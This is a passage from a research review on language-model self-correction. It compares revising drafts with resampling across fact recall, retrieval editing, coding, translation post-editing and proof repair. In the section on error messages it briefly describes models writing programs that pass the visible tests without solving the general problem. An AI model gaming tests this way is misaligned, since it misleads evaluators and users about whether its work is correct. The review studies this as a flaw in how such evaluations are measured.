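More reasoning did not help the models in *The Future of Facts* recall facts. When reasoning effort rose from low to medium, GPT 5.4 still recalled 45% of the facts, and GPT 5.4 mini went from 30% to 31%. The mini model accepted more true statements (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43%, down from 54%), and for a corrector that loss matters more than the gain. The gap between recall and checking narrowed only for the smallest Gemini model, because its checking got worse.

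Calderon and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they compared thinking with no thinking at all. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The two studies are compatible if a little thinking provides most of the benefit. The results may also differ because a lottery number has few related facts that could help a model recall it.

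Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This raised its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2%, so part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. Past about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse.

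The rest of the benefit came mainly from related facts. The researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the list with reasoning switched off. Over repeated attempts, this recovered most of the improvement.

That gives correction a possible advantage over answering from scratch. The related facts in a draft biography could help the corrector recall a date it would not have produced from the question alone. But the draft may also contain false statements, and Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning containing a false fact was much more likely to end in a wrong answer. None of these studies tested whether a draft helps a corrector recall facts.

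Training may improve recall too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't reason as well as they could when recalling something, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

### Looking the fact up

A corrector that can search doesn't need the missing fact in its parameters. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built an early system of this kind around PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. It writes questions about each part of a draft, searches the web and picks the most relevant passage for each question. The model then checks whether the passage conflicts with the draft and, if so, makes the smallest edit it can. One draft dated an Indian pay commission's report to 2016. The system found a page that gave the date as November 2015 and changed the year.

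Human judges found that 35.4% of the sentences in PaLM's own answers to factual questions were fully supported by the evidence before editing, and 43.4% afterwards. The edits kept the draft's intent 90% of the time. An older system with a specially trained editor reached 48.3%, but kept the intent only 16% of the time, because it often condensed the whole draft into one sentence.

The researchers also edited 30 drafts by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, which preserved about 88% of the text. Little of the text therefore needed changing, as the argument for small correctors assumes, but PaLM with a search engine repaired only a fraction of what did.

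Evidence can also mislead a corrector. One draft correctly stated that a police drama had aired on NBC from 1988. The system found a page advertising repeats on another channel, MeTV, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, it correctly changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. Overall, the edits made short factual answers about 5% more accurate, and yes-or-no answers that depended on several steps slightly less accurate.

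The wording of a draft can also bias the search. Searching for the claim that California produces the most peaches returned an article repeating it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, improved the search by splitting each draft into single facts and replacing pronouns with names. "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" is a poor search query until "it" becomes "Mount Rainier". Their score combines how much of the answer the evidence supports with how much of the evidence is relevant. Averaged over up to six sets of questions, their method scored 0.13 to 0.19 higher than RARR, depending on the language model.

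Most of this gain came from finding better evidence, since editing barely changed the scores. With GPT-3.5 on one set of questions, editing raised support for the answers from 0.665 to 0.681, while the relevance of the evidence fell from 0.756 to 0.751. Yan and colleagues also report "abnormal" editing, apparently cases where a revision lowered a score. This happened at a rate of 44% for GPT-3.5 and 20% for Llama 3 70B, the lowest rate among the four models they tried.

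A corrector that can search relies on reading evidence instead of remembering facts. It has to ask a good question, notice where the evidence conflicts with the draft, and copy the right words into the right place, which a small model may well be able to do. With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *PFME* (2024) was 8.7 points better than ChatGPT at detecting different kinds of factual error. In the same paper, editing raised the share of supported claims by 16.2 points in text from Alpaca 13B, but only by 4.6 points in text from ChatGPT.

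Correcting a fact is much easier with retrieval than from memory, but the generator could use the search engine too, which would make answering easier as well. A fair test would give the same evidence to a small model that writes its own answer.

### Deleting and hedging

A corrector that doubts a claim but can't replace it can delete it, which is the right repair for many errors. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had students mark the factual errors in answers from three models. About 47% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers were a wrong name, date or relation, such as the wrong birthday for the footballer Lionel Messi, and could be fixed by changing a few words. The rest included inventions, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick", and claims that nobody could check, such as that he enjoys singing to his family. The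 researchers recommend deleting these because there is no true version to replace them with.

Deleting a claim takes less knowledge than replacing it, and the basketball figures suggest how much this can matter. Suppose a text gives 1,000 scores, of which 900 are right. A corrector with GPT 5.4's abilities rejects 180 of the right scores and 88 of the wrong ones. If it replaces all 268 from memory and gets half of them right, the text has 854 right scores, down from 900. If it deletes them instead, 720 of the remaining 732 scores are right, or 98%, but the text loses 180 right scores.

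Factual precision, the usual measure of success, is the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports. A corrector can raise it by deleting anything doubtful, and the measure doesn't count the information lost. *FactCorrector* rewrites claims that the evidence contradicts and removes those it can neither support nor refute. In the paper's worked example, these changes raised precision from 0.42 to 0.93.

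The paper therefore also measures factual recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target number K. Suppose K is 10 and a draft makes ten claims, six of them supported. Precision and recall are both 60%, and so is their combined score (the harmonic mean). Deleting the four unsupported claims raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 60%, for a combined score of 75%. The combined score reaches 100% only if all four are replaced with supported claims. One weakness of the evaluation is that the critic guiding the corrections is based on the same program that scores the corrected answers.

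Some correctors err in the other direction. Gao and colleagues note that RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, including some it should remove.

Deletion is also useless when the doubtful claim is the whole answer. If someone asks for the capital of France, removing "London" leaves nothing. The corrector can then admit that it doesn't know, or it can hedge. It can hedge by adding a warning or by making the claim less specific, such as naming the winner of a game without the score. A hedge preserves information that might be right, but it helps the reader only if the corrector hedges more often when the claim is wrong than when it is right.

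Small models may be bad at declining to judge answers they lack the knowledge to check. GPT 5.4 nano often refused to give lottery numbers, sensibly, since it never got them right. But when asked whether someone else's numbers were correct, it always gave a verdict.

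## Revising compared with starting again

When a revised answer is better than the draft, part of the gain may come from having another try. A model that answers the same question twice may be right the second time by chance.

A fair test of revision compares it with resampling, where the model gets the same question again without its earlier draft and uses the same amount of compute. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming problems at the first attempt, then revises the 40 failed programs and fixes 8 of them. Revision has raised its score by 8 points, but if it would have solved 10 of the 40 by starting again, seeing the failed programs led it to solve two fewer problems.

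Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a system can use tests to decide when to stop. It keeps any program that passes, so the break rate is zero and only the fix rate matters.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using 300 programming problems. GPT-4 did 5% better than with resampling alone when it wrote ten programs and revised each failure once, but 3% worse when it wrote two programs and revised each failure ten times. Writing more drafts helped more than revising each draft more often, probably because it raised the chance that one of them was close to correct.

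GPT-4 was also poor at explaining its own bugs. When programmers wrote the explanations instead, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. The models are long out of date, but later studies have continued to compare revising with starting again using the same amount of compute.

### Small coding models

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) made this comparison using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote programs for 378 short Python tasks and had up to eight retries at each task it failed. In one condition, the model was given only the task again. In the others, it also saw its failed program, along with a bare notice of failure, the test output, or the test output and a request to explain the bug before rewriting. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the number of output tokens in brackets.

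| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Resampling | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Draft and failure notice | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Draft and test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| Draft, test output and reflection | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

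Revising with test output seems to add 12.2 points over the first drafts for the smallest model, but resampling added 18.3 points with half as many tokens. At 7 billion parameters, resampling was statistically tied with the best condition, reflection, which used 2.5 times as many tokens.

The test output gave the failing input, the expected result and the actual result, but it did not help measurably more than the bare notice at any size.

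İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, got a somewhat different result with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The test set was harder, consisting of 290 combinations of model and task where eight earlier programs had all failed. Given four more attempts at each, the models solved 26 by resampling and 8 when shown their failed code. When they were shown facts from the failed tests as well as the code, the number returned to 26. Those facts helped here, but only enough to offset the harm from showing the failed code.

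### Anchoring

The likely cause of this harm is anchoring, a model's tendency to stay close to a draft it is shown, even when the draft is wrong. Verma compared the text of successive programs. When the models saw their failed program, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when they started again. Asking for an explanation first reduced the copying somewhat, which may be why reflection was the best of the three revising conditions for the two larger models.

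Longer prompts don't seem to be the problem. Verma also put two solved programs for other tasks in the prompt, and accuracy didn't change significantly. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) added up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to programming questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%.

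Models with more accurate first drafts lost less accuracy when shown a failed draft. Verma repeated the experiment with two DeepSeek models and a higher-precision version of the smallest Qwen model. Across all six configurations, the correlation between first-draft accuracy and the effect of showing the draft was 0.96. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model, which solved 20% of tasks at first, lost 13.8 points, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 1.9.

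Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a better model has fewer failed drafts to retry. Dividing each penalty by the share of first drafts that failed gives a loss of 14 to 18 points per hundred failed drafts for the four weakest configurations, 11 for the larger DeepSeek model and 7 for the largest Qwen model. The correlation then falls to about 0.6. Stronger models probably still have an advantage, but the evidence for it comes from only two configurations.

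Anchoring can affect larger models too. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to hard problems and required the models to check them before answering. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model from 52% to 18%, and that of Qwen3 32B from 65% to 41%. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed on these problems, and neither lost more than about 6 points on any of the four competition sets.

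Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect, so better error detection alone would not be enough. Cheng and colleagues trained the 20-billion-parameter model to start again whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. The training raised its accuracy on the ten problems from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it reached without a draft, but also made it worse at using correct drafts.

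Gu and colleagues found that models produce less reasoning when given their earlier answers. With up to seven earlier answers provided, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on programming problems fell to an average of under 2,000 tokens. On one mathematics problem, Qwen3 14B wrongly assumed that the sums of three cubes would be spread evenly over all possible remainders, and so answered 147 instead of the correct 735. Its next solution repeated the assumption and the answer almost word for word.

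### Where repair does better

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about repair. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, had up to four chances to revise a failed program using the error message. Accuracy rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on a second set of 257.

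Those gains are over the first drafts. Arimbur compared repair with resampling only on HumanEval and for only four of the models:

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Tokens, repair | Tokens, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
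| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Model strength could explain much of the disagreement with Verma. Resampling beat repair for the weakest model in the table, which is close in size to Verma's largest, and repair matched or beat resampling for the three stronger models. But the differences are small. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between repair and resampling is 2.4 points, or four problems. Two runs of that model with the same repair prompt differed by more, with 90.9% and 87.8% of the problems solved after two rounds of repair.

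The two studies also used different temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Verma used 0.8 for every retry, while Arimbur used zero for repair and 0.8 for resampling. A temperature of zero can limit repair, because a model that returns the same faulty program gets the same error message and will probably return that program again. Resampling may also have performed worse than it could have, since it never used the model's most likely answer. Arimbur notes that a fair test would need repair with some randomness as well.

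Repair's lower token count comes mainly from how the comparison was set up. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling always produced five programs per problem. Llama 3.3 70B therefore wrote 236 programs with repair and 820 with resampling. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have used at most about 78,000 tokens instead of 231,000, compared with repair's 112,000. This estimate assumes that resampling's first programs failed as often as the drafts in the repair runs. By the same calculation, resampling would also use fewer tokens than repair for the other three models, and would still do so for all four if twice as many first programs failed.

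### What an error message gives away

In Arimbur's experiments, the success rate of repair depended on the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually fixed about 77% of name errors, where a program uses a name it never defined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They fixed only about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong result. A name error comes with a message that identifies the missing name, so the fault is already mostly located. A wrong result may come from any part of the program, or from the whole approach.

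Some of the largest gains may have come from fixing the form of an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but its first score was low partly because its reasoning text sometimes kept the test program from extracting the code. On 50 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at first and eight after repair. Arimbur attributes the zero partly to requirements about how programs read input and print results. An error message can reveal such a requirement, but a model that starts again without the message may repeat the mistake.

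Error messages can also reveal the tests. If a message includes the failed check, it gives the model an input and the expected result. The model may then write a program that passes the test without solving the general problem. This could have inflated the gains in Arimbur's study, where the same tests produced the messages and the final score. But Verma's messages also came from the scoring tests, and the models gained nothing measurable from them. İşcan guarded against such inflation by requiring programs to pass further tests that never appeared in the prompt.

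Gu and colleagues tested how much these messages matter. When models saw errors only from the public example tests, revising did worse than resampling. When they also saw errors from the hidden tests used for scoring, revising caught up for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. Informative messages can therefore close the gap if the model is strong enough to use them, but users don't ordinarily have the hidden tests.

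### Inheriting work that looks finished

Strong models can do very badly when they aren't told that a draft has failed. In *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents took over work that another agent had wrongly submitted as complete. These agents can read files, run commands and edit programs. They received the original request and the modified files, but no error message. The results below are for 90 software tasks, and step counts are relative to the same agent starting from the original files.

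| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success from the failed draft | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 1.02 |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 0.84 |

The median draft already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, so by that measure there was little left to fix. Yet the agents passed only 14–48% of the tests that the drafts failed when they started from the draft, compared with 73–88% when they started from scratch. This is strong evidence against the idea that a task is easier when there is little left to fix.

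In one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash received an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests. It reviewed the changes, ran the visible tests, which all passed, and submitted the package unchanged. When it started from the original files instead, its package passed all 11 hidden tests.

Jinze Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents let the inherited work define what remained to be done. Every agent could have discarded the draft, but none did. Poor detection accounts for much of the loss, but not all of it. GPT-6 Sol was the best at noticing faults, yet in 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, it identified the defect and tried to fix it but still failed the task.

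A new attempt can draw on the failed one. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that predicts when a coding agent is going to fail, stops it and restarts it with something carried over from the failed attempt. The system raised the share of software problems solved by Qwen3.6 27B from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from nothing at the same moments gave 66.8%.

### Drafts worth keeping

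An unfinished draft may contain useful work even if it has no answer. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (Huang and Liu, 2026), a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached its limit of 1,024 tokens on 198 mathematics problems. A second call allowed only a one-line final answer of at most 32 tokens. It produced 18 correct answers when given only the question and 67 when also given the draft.

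The second call did better still when it could choose from four candidate answers, one of which was correct. It then got 92 right without the draft and 118 with it. Keeping the draft turned 39 wrong answers into right ones and 13 right answers into wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the end of the draft. The second call got 116 right with about the last 580 tokens and 96 with a similar amount from the beginning.

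The drafts helped here because they contained calculations that the second call had no room to repeat. Min Huang and Mingyan Liu point out that their results don't show whether reusing a draft works better than restarting with a larger allowance. An unfinished draft also differs from a wrong one, since its reasoning may be correct up to the point where it stops.

The same distinction may explain a result that seems to contradict Gu and colleagues. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on building on earlier attempts and on making independent attempts and voting, with the same total number of tokens for each method. Building on earlier attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six attempts at each of 30 competition problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.7% when it built on earlier attempts and 30.0% when it voted on independent ones. But each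 attempt could use only 4,096 tokens. An independent attempt that ran out of tokens had to be abandoned, while a later attempt in a sequence could continue the work. Gu and colleagues set no special limit on Gemini's thinking, and independent attempts did better in their test.

Drafts are also useful to diffusion language models, which can revise a whole text at once. In *Speculative Correction* (Chen, Wu and Kawaguchi, 2026), a model called LLaDA2.1-flash quickly wrote a rough draft in blocks and then refined the complete text. On school mathematics problems, this method was 89.9% accurate, compared with 84.8% for the model's usual block-by-block method, and 1.2 times faster. A search for better settings for the usual method, within a similar time limit, did not make it as accurate.

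The draft and the refinement were both necessary. The rough drafts alone scored 67.7%. Refinement that started from a blank text scored 0.4%, and a much longer version scored 0.9%. Refinement that started from the drafts fixed 248 wrong answers, broke one right answer, and took about a tenth of the total time. That is a very good ratio of fixes to breaks, but the drafts were deliberately unfinished and left a lot to fix.

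The same model wrote and refined the draft, so the gain isn't evidence about small correctors. Chen and colleagues also had a smaller model generate the draft and the larger one correct it. On harder mathematics problems, the pair scored 29.4%, almost the same as the large model's 30.0%, in less than half the time. On the school problems, the pair scored 75.2% and the large model 84.8%. Drafting with a small model can therefore save a large model time, but this is the reverse of having a small model correct a large one.

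### When each strategy is cheaper

For one more attempt at a failed problem, the choice depends on the chance of success per token. Let q be the chance that a fresh answer is right, r the chance that a repair is right, and k the cost of a repair divided by the cost of a fresh answer. Repair gives more successes per token if

r/q > k.

Arimbur's token counts imply that k was between 3.2 and 3.5, because a repairing model also has to read the failed program and the error message. With k = 3.2, a repair has to be more than 3.2 times as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt. If a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the repair must succeed more than 32% of the time. If a fresh attempt succeeds more than about 31% of the time, no repair can be cheap enough. (Tokens that a model reads usually cost less than tokens it writes, so k is lower in money.)

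Starting again is better when the answer is short and the model often gets such questions right. It also suits weak models, which are the most likely to copy their own mistakes. Fresh attempts can run at the same time, whereas each repair has to wait for the one before it. But if each fresh answer has probability q of being correct, resampling takes 1/q attempts on average. Repair therefore becomes more attractive when q is very small, as long as the error message contains something the model can use. A missing name or a wrong output format is a good case for repair.

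On long tasks, starting again takes more steps per attempt than continuing a bad draft, but it can take fewer steps per success. In the software tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash took 70% as many steps to continue a failed draft as it did on a clean run from the original files, but it succeeded only 20.0% of the time. It therefore used the steps of 3.5 clean runs for each success, compared with 1.4 when it started again. By this rough measure, continuing took 1.4 to 2.6 times as many steps per success as starting again for all five agents. However, nobody told the agents that the draft had failed, and a precise error report could change the result.

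Neither strategy gains much after the first few attempts. In Verma's experiment, about half of the possible improvement came in the first two retries. In Arimbur's, the first two rounds of repair produced 76–95% of it on HumanEval. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes a similar decline in gains and proposes that a model repair its program a few times, then clear the conversation and start again from the original problem.

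## The record of translation editing and proof revision

A company that uses somebody else's translation system can't retrain it, but it can run the translations through its own corrector. This is called automatic post-editing. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, held a post-editing competition every year from 2015 to 2025, which left an unusually long record of how separate correctors perform. Entrants usually received several thousand training examples, each with a sentence, its machine translation and a human correction. They then ran their correctors on new output from the same system.

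Until 2024 the main score was the translation edit rate, or TER. It counts the edits needed to turn a text into the human correction, per 100 words of that correction. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a phrase. In an example from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), a system translates an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish". Two of the four words need replacing, so the TER is 50.

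TER favours correctors that keep the draft's wording. If a corrector wrote "We do not speak Italian", the correction would be good, but its TER would be 50, the same as the wrong draft's, because turning "do not" into "don't" takes one replacement and one deletion.

*Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2024) lists the TER of the unedited translations in each round and how much the best official entry changed it. A negative change is an improvement.

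| Year and languages | Translation system | Untouched TER | Best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 English–Spanish | Phrase-based | 23.84 | +0.31 |
| 2016 English–German | Phrase-based | 24.76 | −3.24 |
| 2017 English–German | Phrase-based | 24.48 | −4.88 |
| 2017 German–English | Phrase-based | 15.55 | −0.26 |
| 2018 English–German | Phrase-based | 24.24 | −6.24 |
| 2018 English–German | Neural | 16.84 | −0.38 |
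| 2019 English–German | Neural | 16.84 | −0.78 |
| 2019 English–Russian | Neural | 16.16 | +0.43 |
| 2020 English–German | Neural | 31.56 | −11.35 |
| 2020 English–Chinese | Neural | 59.49 | −12.13 |
| 2021 English–German | Neural | 18.05 | −0.77 |
| 2022 English–Marathi | Neural | 20.28 | −3.49 |
| 2023 English–Marathi | Neural | 26.60 | +1.13 |
| 2024 English–Hindi | Neural | 46.36 | −19.29 |
| 2024 English–Tamil | Neural | 24.71 | −0.47 |

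Phrase-based systems assemble a translation from fragments of earlier translations, while neural systems generate it with a neural network. In 2018 the organisers used both kinds to translate computing texts. The best corrector saved about a quarter of the edits that the phrase-based translations needed, but only 2% of those the neural ones needed.

The drop seems to be due to the quality of the drafts rather than the kind of system. The German–English translations of 2017 were phrase-based but already good, and correctors could hardly improve them. In 2020 the drafts came from neural systems that had not been adapted to Wikipedia articles, the material being translated, and the gains were large again. The best German entry saved more than a third of the edits, and human judges did not rate it significantly below the human corrections. Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues (2020), in *Findings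 of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, attribute the gains mostly to the poor drafts. The 2021 round also used Wikipedia articles in English and German, but the drafts were much better, and the best gain fell from 11.35 to 0.77.

Zerva and colleagues report a correlation of more than 0.78 between the untouched TER and the best gain. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a draft that needs 16 edits per 100 words can't improve by more than 16 edits. But correctors also saved a smaller share of the edits when the drafts were good. The best corrector saved at most 5% of the edits in the five cases with an untouched TER below 20, and between 20% and 42% in the three cases above 30.

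The 2023 round doesn't fit this pattern. The drafts were fairly poor on average, yet no official entry improved them. Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, attribute this to how the errors were distributed. Over 40% of the translations were perfect or nearly so, and about 20% needed almost complete rewriting. They cite earlier research suggesting that human editors do better to translate afresh once TER exceeds about 40. Few of the drafts were therefore both wrong and worth repairing, and by the break-even rule most of the good ones could only get worse. The best official corrector, a model with 418 million parameters, changed 374 of the 1,000 translations, making 153 better and 165 worse by TER.

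### Language models as editors

One team in 2023 asked GPT-3.5 to correct the translations without training it for the task. It changed 931 of the 1,000, making 187 better and 709 worse, and the TER rose from 26.60 to 54.59. When the team also asked for reasons, the TER rose to 58.55. Human judges found much less damage, giving the version with reasons an average of 64.8 out of 100, compared with 65.9 for the untouched translations and 83.8 for the human corrections. Much of the apparent damage was therefore probably just different wording, but GPT-3.5 still didn't improve the translations.

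Language models trained for the task did far better in 2024, though only where the drafts were poor. The IT-Unbabel team fine-tuned a language model on material that included GPT-4's explanations of translation errors. A separate model then estimated the quality of the draft and the correction and kept whichever it rated higher. For Hindi, the system changed 965 of 1,000 translations, improving 756 and worsening 138, and the TER fell from 46.36 to 27.08. For Tamil, where about half of the drafts were nearly perfect, it changed only 38, improving 19 and worsening 16. Another team trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that lowered the Hindi TER to 30.37.

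In 2025, language models also wrote most of the drafts, and correctors struggled again. The organisers replaced TER with COMET, a neural model that scores translation quality from roughly 0 to 1. For this task COMET used only the source text and the translation, so it didn't penalise a good translation for departing from the draft.

Lavie and colleagues directly compared generating and correcting with two baselines. In one, Google's Gemma 3 27B translated each text from scratch. In the other, the same model edited the draft using automatic estimates of where its errors were. Both left the average score unchanged to three decimal places, so by this measure having the draft was no advantage.

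The winning entry also mostly generated new translations. It used a quality score to choose among six open models and had the chosen one retranslate the text. This raised the average by 0.020, a consistent but small gain. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two translation systems must differ by about 0.048 on this measure for human judges to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. An entry that used an OpenAI model to correct only the errors lowered the average by 0.006. Another, which blanked out the suspect words and had a model fill the gaps, lowered it by 0.011.

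*Log-linear Combinations of Monolingual and Bilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2016) reports a very different result with the networks of that time. One network edited the draft without seeing the original sentence, and another translated the original sentence without seeing the draft. The unedited drafts had a TER of 25.14. The editing network lowered this to 23.37, while the translating network scored 32.31. A weighted combination of four networks of each kind reached 22.38, so the original sentence contained information that the draft had lost.

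This is fairly good evidence that a draft can make the task easier for a weak network. However, TER favored the editing network, because the human corrections started from the same drafts. A good translation with different wording would have scored badly.

Lavie and colleagues see a pattern in these results. Neural correctors could improve phrase-based translations but at first had trouble improving neural ones. Language models could then improve neural translations, but now have trouble improving translations written by language models. So many of the successful correctors were more advanced than the systems they corrected, which is the opposite of a small model correcting a stronger one. The 2020 round is an exception because neural correctors improved neural drafts, but only the correctors had been trained on the subject matter.

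WMT (2026) lists no correction task within its 2026 evaluation task. In a new task, models identify translations that contain no errors, so that people can publish them without further checking.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Translation has no equivalent of the tests a program must pass, but mathematical proof does if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to write and repair Lean proofs.

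1. The model reads a theorem stated in Lean, reasons about it and writes a complete proof.
2. Lean checks the proof. If it is valid, the attempt ends.
3. If not, the model receives Lean's error messages about the failed proof.
4. The model writes a repaired proof, and Lean checks that too. The model gets up to two rounds of repair.

The same model drafts and repairs the proofs, so the generator and corrector are the same size. The corrector never breaks a correct proof, because it receives only failed ones.

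Lin and colleagues tested the models on 244 problems at the level of high-school competitions. A problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one attempt.

| Model | Attempts | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32 | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| 8 billion | 1,024 | 87.9% | 89.3% |
| 32 billion | 32 | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 32 billion | 1,024 | 91.8% | 92.6% |

With 32 attempts, each model solved five or six more problems when it could correct its answers. The relative gain was larger on 644 university competition problems, where the larger model solved 57 instead of 43, still only 9% of the set.

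Using the extra tokens for fresh attempts instead of correction would probably have added less. An attempt could use up to 40,000 tokens with correction and 30,000 without. Going from 32 to 1,024 attempts, or five doublings, added 3.7 points for the larger model, about 0.7 per doubling. At that rate, using a third more tokens for fresh attempts would have added about 0.3 points, while correction added 2.3. This estimate is rough, because early attempts add more than later ones and many proofs may stop well short of the token limit. But even tripling the number of attempts would have added only about 1.2 points at the same rate.

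Repair therefore looks better here than it did for small coding models. Two likely reasons are that Lean's messages help locate the fault and that half of the inputs in the reinforcement learning stage were failed proofs for the model to repair.

With 32 attempts, however, the 8-billion-parameter model with correction still solved fewer problems than the 32-billion-parameter model without it, so correction helped less than extra size. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has 671 billion parameters, produced some of the repair examples the models trained on. Yet even without correction, the 8-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the high-school problems, 84.6% to 82.4%, which suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to ability when models differ this much in training.

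Anchoring also affects proofs. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes how correction with Lean's messages fixes mechanical slips but keeps the search close to the first proof's structure. Its example is the theorem that the nth number that is not a perfect square (2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and so on) is n plus the square root of n, rounded to the nearest whole number. Goedel-Prover-V2 based its first proof on a faulty chain of intermediate results and kept that chain when it revised. Fresh attempts with the same amount of computation found a valid proof. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the problem.

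Some systems limit anchoring by combining repair with fresh starts. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) uses Goedel-Prover-V2 with two correction attempts per pass and up to 32 passes. If a theorem is still unproved, the system splits it into smaller statements and tries to prove each separately.

Lean's guarantee also covers only the formal statement it receives. Lin and colleagues had people examine a sample of unsolved problems from an older training set, and over 80% were wrong translations of the original mathematics. A prover may never be able to prove such a statement, or may prove it without proving what the mathematician meant.

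### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which no program can certify step by step. In DeepSeekMath-V2, one model both writes such proofs and judges them. Its developers trained it to find and fix faults in its own reasoning before it finishes. They also added a check on the verdicts, called meta-verification, because a model acting as verifier may report faults that don't exist.

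*Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a loop adapted from this system:

1. The model writes a pool of candidate proofs.
2. It judges each proof several times. A verdict is 0 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 1 for a correct proof, and the proof's score is the average.
3. It takes the highest-scoring proofs and revises them using the comments from their harshest verdicts.
4. It adds the revised proofs to the pool and judges them too.
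5. The loop ends when a proof gets a perfect score or the rounds run out, and the system returns the proof with the highest score.

Suppose four verdicts on a proof are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Its score is their average, 0.625, and the comments attached to the 0 guide the revision. This is sensible if the 0 reflects a real gap that the other verdicts don't. If the gap is imaginary, the model may damage a sound proof, but the original stays in the pool and can still be selected. Missing a real gap is more serious, because if no verdict reflects it, the wrong proof gets a perfect score and the loop stops.

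*QED* (2026) reports that a prover and verifier that share the same context tend to reason in circles, so it runs them as separate agents. It also reports that models skip the hardest part of a proof and keep working on the easy steps. The prover must therefore mark the key original step, and the verifier enforces this requirement. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs. In tests on 18 research projects, QED solved five open ones, and experts in each field assessed the proofs.

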